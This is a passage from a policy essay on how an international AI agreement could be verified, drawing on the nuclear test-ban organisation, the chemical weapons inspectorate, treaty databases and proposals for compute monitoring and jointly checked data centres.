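Blix's rule for intelligence was "one-way traffic". Governments could tell inspectors where to look, but would get no private information in return. The Amorim panel also allowed inspectors to go back to whoever supplied a tip and ask questions, which is sensible because a vague tip may be useless otherwise.

One-way sharing gives intelligence services less reason to help inspectors and does not stop them from sending false leads, but it removes a host country's main reason to see inspectors as spies. The coalition's technical body would instead pass everything to Washington and Beijing. That would be fair between those two, but a third country would be in much the same position as Iraq, with inspectors in its buildings reporting to foreign powers that might one day attack it.

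UNMOVIC promised those who gave it intelligence that very few people would see it. An AI agency would have to promise the same, but someone outside that small group must be able to investigate if a government misuses the agency, which Annan could not do. A few cleared auditors from rival countries might fill this role, examining how the agency obtained and used a tip without learning the name of its source.

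The few people who see raw intelligence must also be able to interpret it. UNSCOM helped record Iraqi messages but depended on governments to decode them, so it learned only what those governments chose to share. The Amorim panel wanted the UN to be able to interpret aerial and satellite photographs itself. An AI agency that needed American analysts to explain American thermal images of a building in Inner Mongolia would be passing on an accusation it could not check itself.

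## The nuclear test-ban organisation: shared sensors and national judgement

UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its evidence and for help interpreting it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, by contrast, gathers and processes the evidence itself and leaves judgement to its member states.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were hard to verify because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political rather than scientific. Inspections could also be used for spying.

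If there had been 100 unexplained tremors a year, seven inspections would have left 93 unexamined and three would have left 97. So few inspections could have deterred cheating only by making it risky. The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It set up no international body, so each country checked the others with its own sensors. The United States went on testing underground until 1992.

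### 337 facilities

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including underground ones. Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete:

| Facilities | Number | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 170 | Shaking in the ground |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
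| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

In February 2026, 307 of these were certified and running. The host countries own and operate the stations under the authority of the organisation's staff, and the organisation pays most of the costs.

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Every member can get the raw data, the processed results and, on request, the methods behind them. This gives a country without seismologists the same analysis that the United States receives. It also lets countries with good seismologists check the centre's work.

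The centre's analysts locate each event, estimate its size and screen out those that look natural. They do not declare violations, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states. Once the treaty is in force, an Executive Council of 51 governments could take up a complaint and ask the accused state to put things right, but this would normally need 34 votes.

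### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has carried out the only declared nuclear tests this century, and the network detected all of them. *North Korea Nuclear Tests* reproduces the times and yields below from work by Yao and colleagues. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

| Date | Time (UTC) | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Stations that recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 01:35 | 0.5 | 22 |
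| 25 May 2009 | 00:54 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 61 |
| 12 February 2013 | 02:57 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | 96 |
| 6 January 2016 | 01:30 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | – |
| 9 September 2016 | 00:30 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | Over 100 |
| 3 September 2017 | 03:30 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | Over 100 |

CTBTO explains that the station counts rose partly because the later bombs were bigger and partly because the network was growing. After the September 2016 test, members could see the data immediately and the first automatic analysis soon afterwards, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). Staff briefed them in person eight hours after the explosion.

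Seismic stations can show that something exploded, but not that it was nuclear. Confirming that requires detecting radioactive gas, which may take weeks to escape and drift to a station, or may never escape. A station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. No station detected any after the 2009 test, but stations in Japan and Russia did after the 2013 test. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* therefore described the largest explosion only as "consistent with a man-made explosion" until radioactive evidence could confirm more. Governments did not have to be so careful, and North Korea had itself announced the test.

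Estimates of yield are much less exact than estimates of time and place. The organisation put the 2017 explosion at 100 to 600 kilotons, while independent estimates ranged from 120 to 160, according to WBGO (2017). The organisation measured a magnitude of 6.1, and the US Geological Survey measured about 6.3. By a common rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the magnitude, so a difference of 0.2 nearly doubles the estimated yield.

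### What it takes to send inspectors

Once the treaty is in force, any member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires the request to be based on data from the shared network, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both. The state must have obtained its own information in keeping with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. A request could therefore cite a satellite photograph of fresh drilling, but could not rest on a defector's story alone.

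Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means because, as FAS's *Article IV* explains, they expected the states with the best equipment to use it in a discriminatory way. They lost the argument, and the treaty also forbids members from interfering with each other's national technical means, although a state may still shield sensitive sites unrelated to testing. The shared network partly makes up for the inequality in equipment, because a country with no satellites can base a request on the network's data alone.

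The procedure is quick by diplomatic standards. The accused government hears of the request within six hours and has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The accuser and the accused can speak but cannot vote. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

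The inspectors then send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval and carry on unless 26 members vote to end the inspection. They can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days. They need 26 votes to stay for up to 70 more days or to drill for samples. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive material underground, and gases from it can seep out for weeks, so inspectors who arrive after six days may still find good evidence.

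### Why the inspectors are still rehearsing

None of this can happen until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. Nine of them have not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. President Clinton signed for the United States 30 years ago, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but this did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because Tonga isn't one of the 44.

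For now, inspectors can only practise. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, held a mock inspection in Namibia in November 2026. One group played the inspectors, others played the suspected country and its accusers, and the organisers had hidden clues in the landscape.

The monitoring network works anyway because a preparatory commission runs it provisionally. The United States has finished its share of the infrasound stations without ratifying the treaty. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) reports that the last one, in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October.

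But the arrangement is fragile. The Brussels Times reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring (*EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). The United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

### A disputed tremor in China

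The network can provide evidence about an alleged test without inspectors. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of hiding tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In a CTBTO (2026) statement the same day, Floyd said that the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

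American officials then said the alleged test took place at 9:18 UTC, with a magnitude of about 2.75. They used data from a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). On 17 February, Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so CTBTO could not establish their cause from its data alone.

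NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that one signal had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves. This can indicate an explosion, which pushes outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake rock slips sideways. But a small earthquake can show the same pattern when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could "not confirm or refute" the accusation.

Decoupling makes the question harder. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American study which found that decoupling in hard rock could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) re-examines that day's seismic records and sets out three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the data centre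 missed, or no test at all. China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

The shared data made this dispute much better informed than the one over Russia's 9M729 missile, but did not settle it. Norwegian scientists could examine the American claim within days, and everyone now argues about the same two small signals. An inspection might have settled the matter, though perhaps not in one visit, because the organisation's estimated positions for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart and an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across.

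### The American network

The United States monitors nuclear tests itself rather than relying on the test-ban organisation in Vienna. The Air Force Technical Applications Center in Florida runs a network of more than 3,600 sensors, over ten times as many as the shared network will have, and flies aircraft that collect radioactive debris. It detected all six North Korean tests. Six of its seismic stations also send data to the shared network.

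The centre reports to the US government, which chooses what to publish. On 30 September 2026, the government set off conventional explosives underground as part of its continuing effort to get better at detecting small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Every member has the right to judge the evidence, but only a few have much evidence of their own. For most of the others, the test-ban organisation's data is the only check on what the United States tells them.

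### France's satellite agency

The test-ban treaty mentions satellites only as something its members might add later. Much earlier, in a memorandum for the UN, the French Government (1978) had proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to help verify arms agreements and monitor crises. The agency would first interpret pictures that governments supplied, then build ground stations to receive images directly from their satellites, and finally launch its own satellites.

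The UN General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea of an international satellite monitoring agency, with both superpowers among the 18 abstentions (Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, 1986). The experts' study, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (UNODA, 1983), found no technical or legal barrier. The experts expected even an agency with its own satellites to cost well under 1 percent of the world's annual military spending. One percent was then roughly $5 billion, so this was a loose ceiling.

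The superpowers preferred to verify agreements themselves, and the Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to a specific disarmament treaty. Both also had an advantage to protect, because they owned nearly all the world's reconnaissance satellites. The agency would have shown other governments what only the superpowers could see, including their own bases.

According to *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), support spread from some NATO members and neutral countries such as Sweden to the non-aligned states, but nobody built the agency. Even its cheap first stage would have depended on images from the two governments least willing to share them.

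Commercial satellites have largely removed that obstacle. *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (Hashimoto, 1994) proposed reviving the agency with civilian satellites alongside military ones. The IAEA now buys satellite images from many companies. An AI body could set up the first stage of the French plan with a budget and some good analysts. Satellite companies still need licences from their home governments, which can restrict what they sell, so the body should buy from companies in several countries.

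### Sensors for AI

An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the tester agrees. More than 100 stations recorded North Korea's 2017 test, all of them outside the country, so North Korea could not switch them off. An AI training run sends very little across a border, apart from heat that satellites can sometimes detect. An AI monitoring network modelled on the test-ban system would therefore need to place sensors on chips or power supplies, or collect trade records.

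Trade records are the closest match to seismic data because several countries hold them. When a chip travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to a buyer in the Gulf, the factory, shippers, customs offices and banks each record part of the transaction. A smuggler would have to falsify several of these records consistently. Cross-checking records works much less well for chips that China makes and uses at home.

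Sensors on chips and power supplies are easier to cheat than the test-ban network's stations, because they sit in the suspect's own building and no station abroad can check their readings. The test-ban network already authenticates its stations' data, but an AI network would need much stronger protection against tampering. The AI network would also have no sensors in an undeclared data centre, whereas a seismic station can detect a test at an undeclared site.

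Sharing everything with every member would be harder too. Seismic records from Nevada reveal little that the United States wants to hide, but detailed power records from an American AI laboratory could show rivals when the laboratory trains its models and perhaps how. Daley suggests that a jointly governed secretariat should receive only narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looks wrong. This would protect more secrets, but outsiders could not check the raw data as the Norwegians did. Daley also warns that better AI analysis would help verifiers both find violations and infer secrets from the same records.

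The easiest part of the test-ban system to copy is probably its early start. Its monitoring network has operated for decades without a treaty in force, and the United States and China could similarly begin pooling trade records and satellite images before they agree on any limit. They should not copy the rule that lets any one of 44 countries hold up inspections indefinitely.

The restriction on evidence would also work poorly for AI. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test without an informant, but an AI treaty that accepted only technical evidence would exclude the whistleblowers most likely to expose a small secret project.

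## The chemical weapons organisation: who may order an inspection

Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors can go to a suspicious site only if 30 governments vote to send them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors go unless a large majority of governments stops them within hours. Both MIRI drafts for AI borrow the convention's idea of a challenge inspection, but not its voting rule. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

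The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty for its 193 member states. It has a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 member states and about 100 inspectors.

### Inspecting private companies

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have lawful uses. Pharmaceutical factories, for example, may use chlorine, although putting it in a bomb is illegal. Companies that make or use certain chemicals therefore declare their plants, and inspectors visit to check that the activity there matches the declaration. Data centres would face similar visits because they too can be used for both lawful and prohibited purposes.

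Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the strict accounting used for nuclear material doesn't suit most of the chemical industry, so inspectors rely on risk assessment and spot checks. Trapp advised negotiators on the treaty and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. An AI inspectorate would probably need both strict accounting and spot checks, because it could count every chip but only sample the computations run on them.

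Spot checks take a long time to cover an industry. By June 2014, after 17 years, inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. That is about 120 new sites a year, though inspectors were also watching the destruction of weapons. At that pace, first visits to all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take between three and eleven years.

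Members were also slow to submit their declarations. At the end of 1999, more than two years after the treaty took effect, almost a third of them had not submitted their first one, and the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry. The OPCW mostly treated this as an administrative problem and offered help. Rival states would probably be less patient about late declarations of AI chips.

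Companies and governments can protect their secrets through "managed access". A host may remove sensitive papers, displays and equipment before inspectors enter (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and the inspectors' report must assess how much access they received.

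This would work well for counting chips, because an operator could cover the screens, lock away the customer records and let inspectors walk along the racks. It would work less well for checking what the chips had been used for. A chemical company can let inspectors test a pipe for nerve agent without revealing its recipe, but an AI company would have to show them its training code, which is itself a trade secret.

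### Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes

Article IX of the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, at declared or undeclared sites. The requesting government sends its reasons to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. If the paperwork is in order, preparations begin immediately. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

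The council also has 12 hours, but only to stop the inspection. It can do so if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspection therefore cannot be stopped if 11 members don't vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, but they presumably still count towards the 41. If both sit on the council, only nine other members need to withhold their votes, and they can do that by not attending.

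The accused government cannot lawfully refuse an inspection, but it can delay one. The accuser proposes a boundary around the site, and the host may propose a different one within 24 hours of the team's arrival. The host must then take the inspectors to its own boundary, where they can negotiate for another 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's boundary becomes final. At a large AI data centre, four days would be enough to finish a forbidden run and delete the records. Both AI drafts are stricter about timing, since they require access within 24 hours, but neither has a rule for deciding where a suspected site ends, which could matter a great deal for a data hall inside a military base.

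Members also disagree about whether a government must consult before it requests an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union replies that the negotiators deliberately changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading seems right, but an AI treaty should state explicitly whether consultation is required, because waiting for a reply to a formal question could delay an inspection by ten days under the chemical treaty and five under the AI drafts.

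### Four rules compared

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test-ban treaty | ISIA | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| What the council votes on | Stopping the inspection | Approving it | Approving it | Approving it |
| Votes needed | 31 | 30 | Probably 8 | 2 |
| If the council does nothing | Inspectors go | Inspectors stay at home | Inspectors stay at home | Inspectors stay at home |
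| Fewest members who can prevent it | 31, by voting against | 22, by not voting in favour | 6, by staying away | 1 |
| Can the accuser and the accused vote? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Scher and colleagues write that the coalition's challenge inspections are "modeled after" those in the chemical weapons treaty, and they quote the sentence that gives every member the right to request one. They leave out the end of the sentence, which also gives the member the right to have the inspection carried out "anywhere without delay". In their own draft, a member has only the right to request an inspection. The ISIA treaty's notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website describe the OPCW too, but that treaty's council would also have to approve each visit.

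The drafts differ from the chemical treaty in two other ways. They limit inspections to 20 a year in each country, whereas the OPCW has no limit. They also let the accused government reject individual inspectors, whereas the OPCW's Director-General chooses the team.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the chemical weapons treaty, under which none of them can block an inspection of its own military bases. This weakens the argument that Washington and Beijing would never join an AI agreement without a veto. They might still refuse the OPCW's rule for AI, because chemical weapons matter much less to their power than AI does, and accepting the rule for chemical weapons does them no harm while nobody uses it.

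A compromise might keep the council's power to stop an inspection but require more than one country to support using it. This could not work in a council of two, so the coalition would first have to admit other members.

### Why nobody has asked

The treaty's members have rehearsed challenge inspections, including one in the United States in 2001, but have never requested a real one. In a policy paper, the Arms Control Association (2021) urged them to set a precedent.

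One explanation is that a request would expose intelligence, because the accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion. In 2000, the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist on chemical weapons, suggested that Washington did not want to reveal its sources. This explanation is plausible for Iran but much less so for Syria, where victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks.

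Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. The accused government would then claim the result proved its innocence and use it to discredit the OPCW. Greengarden replies that the accuser could ask again, since the treaty doesn't limit the number of requests, but a second request would be harder to justify to other governments. The risk is probably smaller for undeclared chips, which are harder to remove than a few gas cylinders, but just as serious for a training run that has already ended.

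Countries might also request inspections in retaliation. If the United States requested an inspection in Inner Mongolia, China could request one at an American intelligence agency's data centre the next day. Greengarden suggests that several countries should make a request together, and expects the OPCW's council to reject a retaliatory one as frivolous. That expectation seems optimistic, because the same rule protects honest and retaliatory requests, and a retaliatory one would survive if about ten members were sympathetic, undecided or absent. The AI drafts' limit of 20 inspections a year is a sensible answer, and it doesn't require a vote.

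The last explanation is that powerful allies protect violators. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) conclude in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that governments don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator whose patron is a great power. They therefore suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger some inspections automatically. Russia had only one vote in 41 and could not have stopped an inspection in Syria. But Syria could have turned the inspectors away, and Russia's veto in the UN Security Council would have protected Syria from the consequences.

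The suspected state can also be a great power. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. No inspection followed, and the OPCW called the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated".

No single explanation covers all of these cases, but voting rules don't seem to be the main problem. Greengarden counts 12 council members that would probably have supported an inspection in Syria in April 2018, enough to stop the council from blocking a request, but no member state made one. The OPCW's staff could not request an inspection because the treaty reserves that right for member states, as the think tank FDD (2021) points out. Both AI drafts improve on this by letting the central body's analysts bring a case to the council.

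Tucker also warned that the right would become harder to use the longer it went unused, because the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation. An AI treaty could avoid this by having each side inspect a few sites at short notice every year, whether or not it suspects anything.

### Missiles instead of inspectors

On 7 April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a building in Douma, near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites they associated with Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one site, the Barzah research centre.

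OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a special decision of the council. On the second visit they saw nothing that broke the treaty, and their samples contained no listed chemicals. These findings did not clear the centre, because Syria had five weeks' notice of the first visit, the inspectors did not see every area on that visit, and they might have overlooked ordinary chlorine. But inspectors could have examined the site again in a challenge inspection before the missiles destroyed any evidence there.

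The three governments were confident in their own intelligence, so they had little to gain from an inspection and risked an awkward result. A government with credible evidence about a hidden data centre might reason the same way.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

Syria had joined the treaty in September 2013. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, which foreign governments and companies helped to remove and destroy. Doing this during a civil war was an achievement, but it covered only what Syria had declared, and chemical attacks continued. Researchers have documented at least 336 during the war and attribute about 98 percent of them to the government.

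From 2014, an OPCW mission investigated whether attackers had used chemical weapons, but it had no authority to identify them. A joint investigation with the UN had that authority and found Syria responsible for several attacks. Russia then vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council and several attempts to replace it, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the lack of anyone to assign blame a "major gap".

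Britain took the question to the OPCW's conference, where no member has a veto. On 27 June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. That November, Russia and its allies tried to limit the new power and lost by 82 to 30, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

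The new team planned to start with ten specialists. In April 2020, it concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Three months later, the Executive Council voted to act on the report, with only Russia, China and Iran voting against (Rappler). The council also inferred that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons (HSToday). In April 2021, the members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation.

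The penalty came four years after the attack and did not force Syria to reveal the rest of its weapons. As in Iraq, the inspection rules had not been enough, and inspectors gained much better access only after a change in who held power. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in.

The team's findings still had influence, since only three council members voted against acting on them. But assigning blame made the OPCW more political. Trapp thinks its ways of handling violations worked well until the attacks in Syria and then became geopolitical. Members had usually adopted the budget by consensus, but in 2018 they had to vote on it because Russia and its allies objected. An AI agency that accused a great power would have to expect similar opposition, so its funding should not depend on the agreement of the countries it inspects.

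### Russian officers outside the headquarters

In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, near the OPCW's headquarters. Their hired car contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The organisation was then dealing with the Douma attack and the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. The Netherlands expelled the four men, then made the case public in October. Russia denied that they had been there to hack anything.

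The Dutch stopped this attempt, but the OPCW had depended on a national intelligence service for its protection. An AI agency would be a far more attractive target, because it could hold copies of trained models and the names of whistleblowers. The United States and China would already receive everything that the coalition's technical body held, but every other country's intelligence service would have a reason to hack it. The agency could reduce the risk by testing models inside the data centres where they were trained, so that its headquarters would hold no models to steal.

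## Designs that divide the work between international inspectors and states

Two countries that sign an arms treaty usually inspect each other, while larger groups often leave the job to an international body. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured this pattern across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. An institution did the inspecting 47.4 percent of the time in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9 percent in bilateral ones.

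Large treaties use international inspectors partly because there are too many pairs of members for countries to inspect each other. A treaty between two countries has one pair, while the 193 members of the chemical weapons treaty form 18,528. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They therefore see a strong precedent for using international inspectors in a large AI treaty.

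The precedent is weaker than that. The percentages fit a split of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 38 multilateral ones, with institutions inspecting in 3 of the bilateral mechanisms and 18 of the multilateral ones, slightly less than half. The sample is also small, since the full database holds 128 agreements according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), and a treaty with many mechanisms counts several times.

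International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use inspections as a backup. But the superpowers may have needed fewer shared sensors because they had their own satellites.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same database, suggests that international inspection is often less thorough than inspection by states. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors could see and whether a state could delay them. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored above 50: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the INF Treaty (53.7). The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, scored 18.8. But the 2015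 nuclear deal with Iran, which involved several governments and IAEA inspectors, reached 48.8. The exact scores mean little because the researchers chose the weights themselves. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the Washington-Moscow treaties to political symmetry, because each superpower could demand from the other whatever it had to accept itself.

Together, the two studies support an arrangement in which the United States and China inspect each other and an international body inspects everyone else. Other countries would probably resent this, as many resent the special position of the nuclear powers, unless the body could also see the results of the American and Chinese inspections.

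### Protection for satellites in larger treaties

Such a mixture would still need rules to protect national intelligence gathering. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that their data contain ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all from bilateral treaties. They think protecting these methods in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

Article XV of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, forbids both interference with verification and concealment. The only concealment it allows is the cover that armies use in normal training, maintenance and operations. The nuclear test-ban treaty also forbids interference. According to FAS, this means that members may not blind or jam each other's satellites, and the wording follows earlier treaties, including the CFE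 treaty. Either the Uppsala sample omits these clauses or the researchers classified them differently.

A large AI treaty could therefore have central inspectors and still protect every member's right to watch the others. The CFE treaty also covers "multinational" technical means, so countries that could not afford their own satellites could share them with the same legal protection.

The treaty also fixed the number of inspections that each country had to accept. It barred allies from inspecting each other to defeat the system, because a country's friends could otherwise have used up its quota with easy visits. Any AI treaty with a yearly limit on inspections should include the same ban.

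### A monitoring network with automatic alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would deal with companies as the OPCW does and monitor continuously as the test-ban organisation does. Its Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data from power grids, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and measurements volunteered by companies. International inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and inspect others when a member asked or the data looked unusual.

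The third and most original part of the proposal is that certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. Suppose a company declares that its data centre only answers customers' questions. The centre's power use should then rise and fall with demand. If it stays almost level for three weeks, the chips might be training a model instead, and inspectors would visit even if the host country had powerful allies.

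This would help with the problem that nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, but governments would argue about the threshold for an alarm. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would raise 120 false alarms a year, more than one for every inspector the OPCW has. Members would want a less sensitive alarm, which would make cheating easier to hide. A reasonable compromise might be for an alarm to freeze the site's records and start a short deadline for explaining them, with an inspection to follow if the explanation failed.

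The network would also depend on data that the country it was checking could falsify, and national intelligence agencies would still have to look for undeclared sites. But the agencies could use the network to protect their sources. An agency could quietly suggest that the network's analysts examine a particular district's power records. If the analysts found something odd, that finding could justify an inspection without exposing the agency's informant.

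### Paying inspectors and keeping up with AI

The same study doubts whether the proposed organisation could hire and keep skilled inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses their experience.

Member states could solve the pay problem. Paying a hundred inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a third of the price of 10,000 H100s in 2025. It is harder to decide what work inspectors may do after they leave. Banning them from the industry for several years would protect companies' secrets, but inspectors would reasonably expect higher salaries in return.

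The more serious doubt is whether the organisation's rules could keep up with AI. The chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still mostly work because chemical weapons have changed little, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Automatic alarms are especially likely to become outdated, since an alarm designed around one year's training methods may miss the next year's. The organisation would need the power to change its rules quickly, much as the ISIA's Director-General could.

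### A data centre that both sides check

If equipment can prove that a declared data centre followed the rules, the choice between international and national inspectors could matter somewhat less, and who built and examined the equipment would matter more.

Harack and colleagues describe a possible design in which both sides first inspect the hardware in the operator's data centre and then continue to monitor it. As the chips work, the equipment produces "cryptographic commitments" to the code, the data and the model. A commitment is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the original changes the commitment, but nobody can reconstruct the original from the commitment.

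The operator later sends the encrypted originals to a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country, that both sides have checked and guard together. Machines there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints and run the other side's tests on them. Both governments learn the result, for example that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, and the machines then delete the data. This process keeps the operator's model secret. It also keeps the tests secret, so the operator cannot design a model to pass them.

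Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that can produce the fingerprints. Using these would be quicker, but China would have to trust chips that an American company designed, or the United States would have to trust Huawei's, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices in the data centre's network could instead record fingerprints of all the traffic between the chips. The two countries could make these devices together in older, less sensitive factories. Harack and colleagues think some equipment of this general kind might take only months to build, but the network scheme still needs research.

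The method works only for rules that software can test, so "no run above 10²⁴ FLOP" is much easier to check than "no research towards superintelligence". It also cannot fully check work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive data through them. That includes a lot of ordinary work, since AI agents now use such tools constantly.

If software can't settle a question, a human assessor could examine the material inside the sealed building and send out only a yes or a no. Harack and colleagues suggest signalling the answer with a flag visible to both sides from outside. The assessor might then have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or, in an extreme case, live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations, which seems right.

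Construction of a neutral data centre could start now, but there is no publicly known way to secure one against the best state hackers. Each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the centre's memory at any moment. In an early experiment described in Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. The experiment shows that the basic exchange is possible, but those organisations wanted it to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the method would cope with a government trying to break it.

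Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run the checks. The United States and China could examine each other's equipment directly, but other countries would then have to believe both of them. An international body could bring in specialists from many countries, though that would let more people study the equipment for weaknesses.

The same approach might reassure governments that fear declaring their data centres would create a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a small data centre built into a shipping container, seal it and fit it with sensors. Its owner could then move it anywhere and keep the location secret while the sensors continued to report. This idea is speculative, since a rival might find the container by setting off a loud event and timing when the sensors recorded the vibration. It would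 also work poorly for a country that wanted to be able to attack data centres after a violation.

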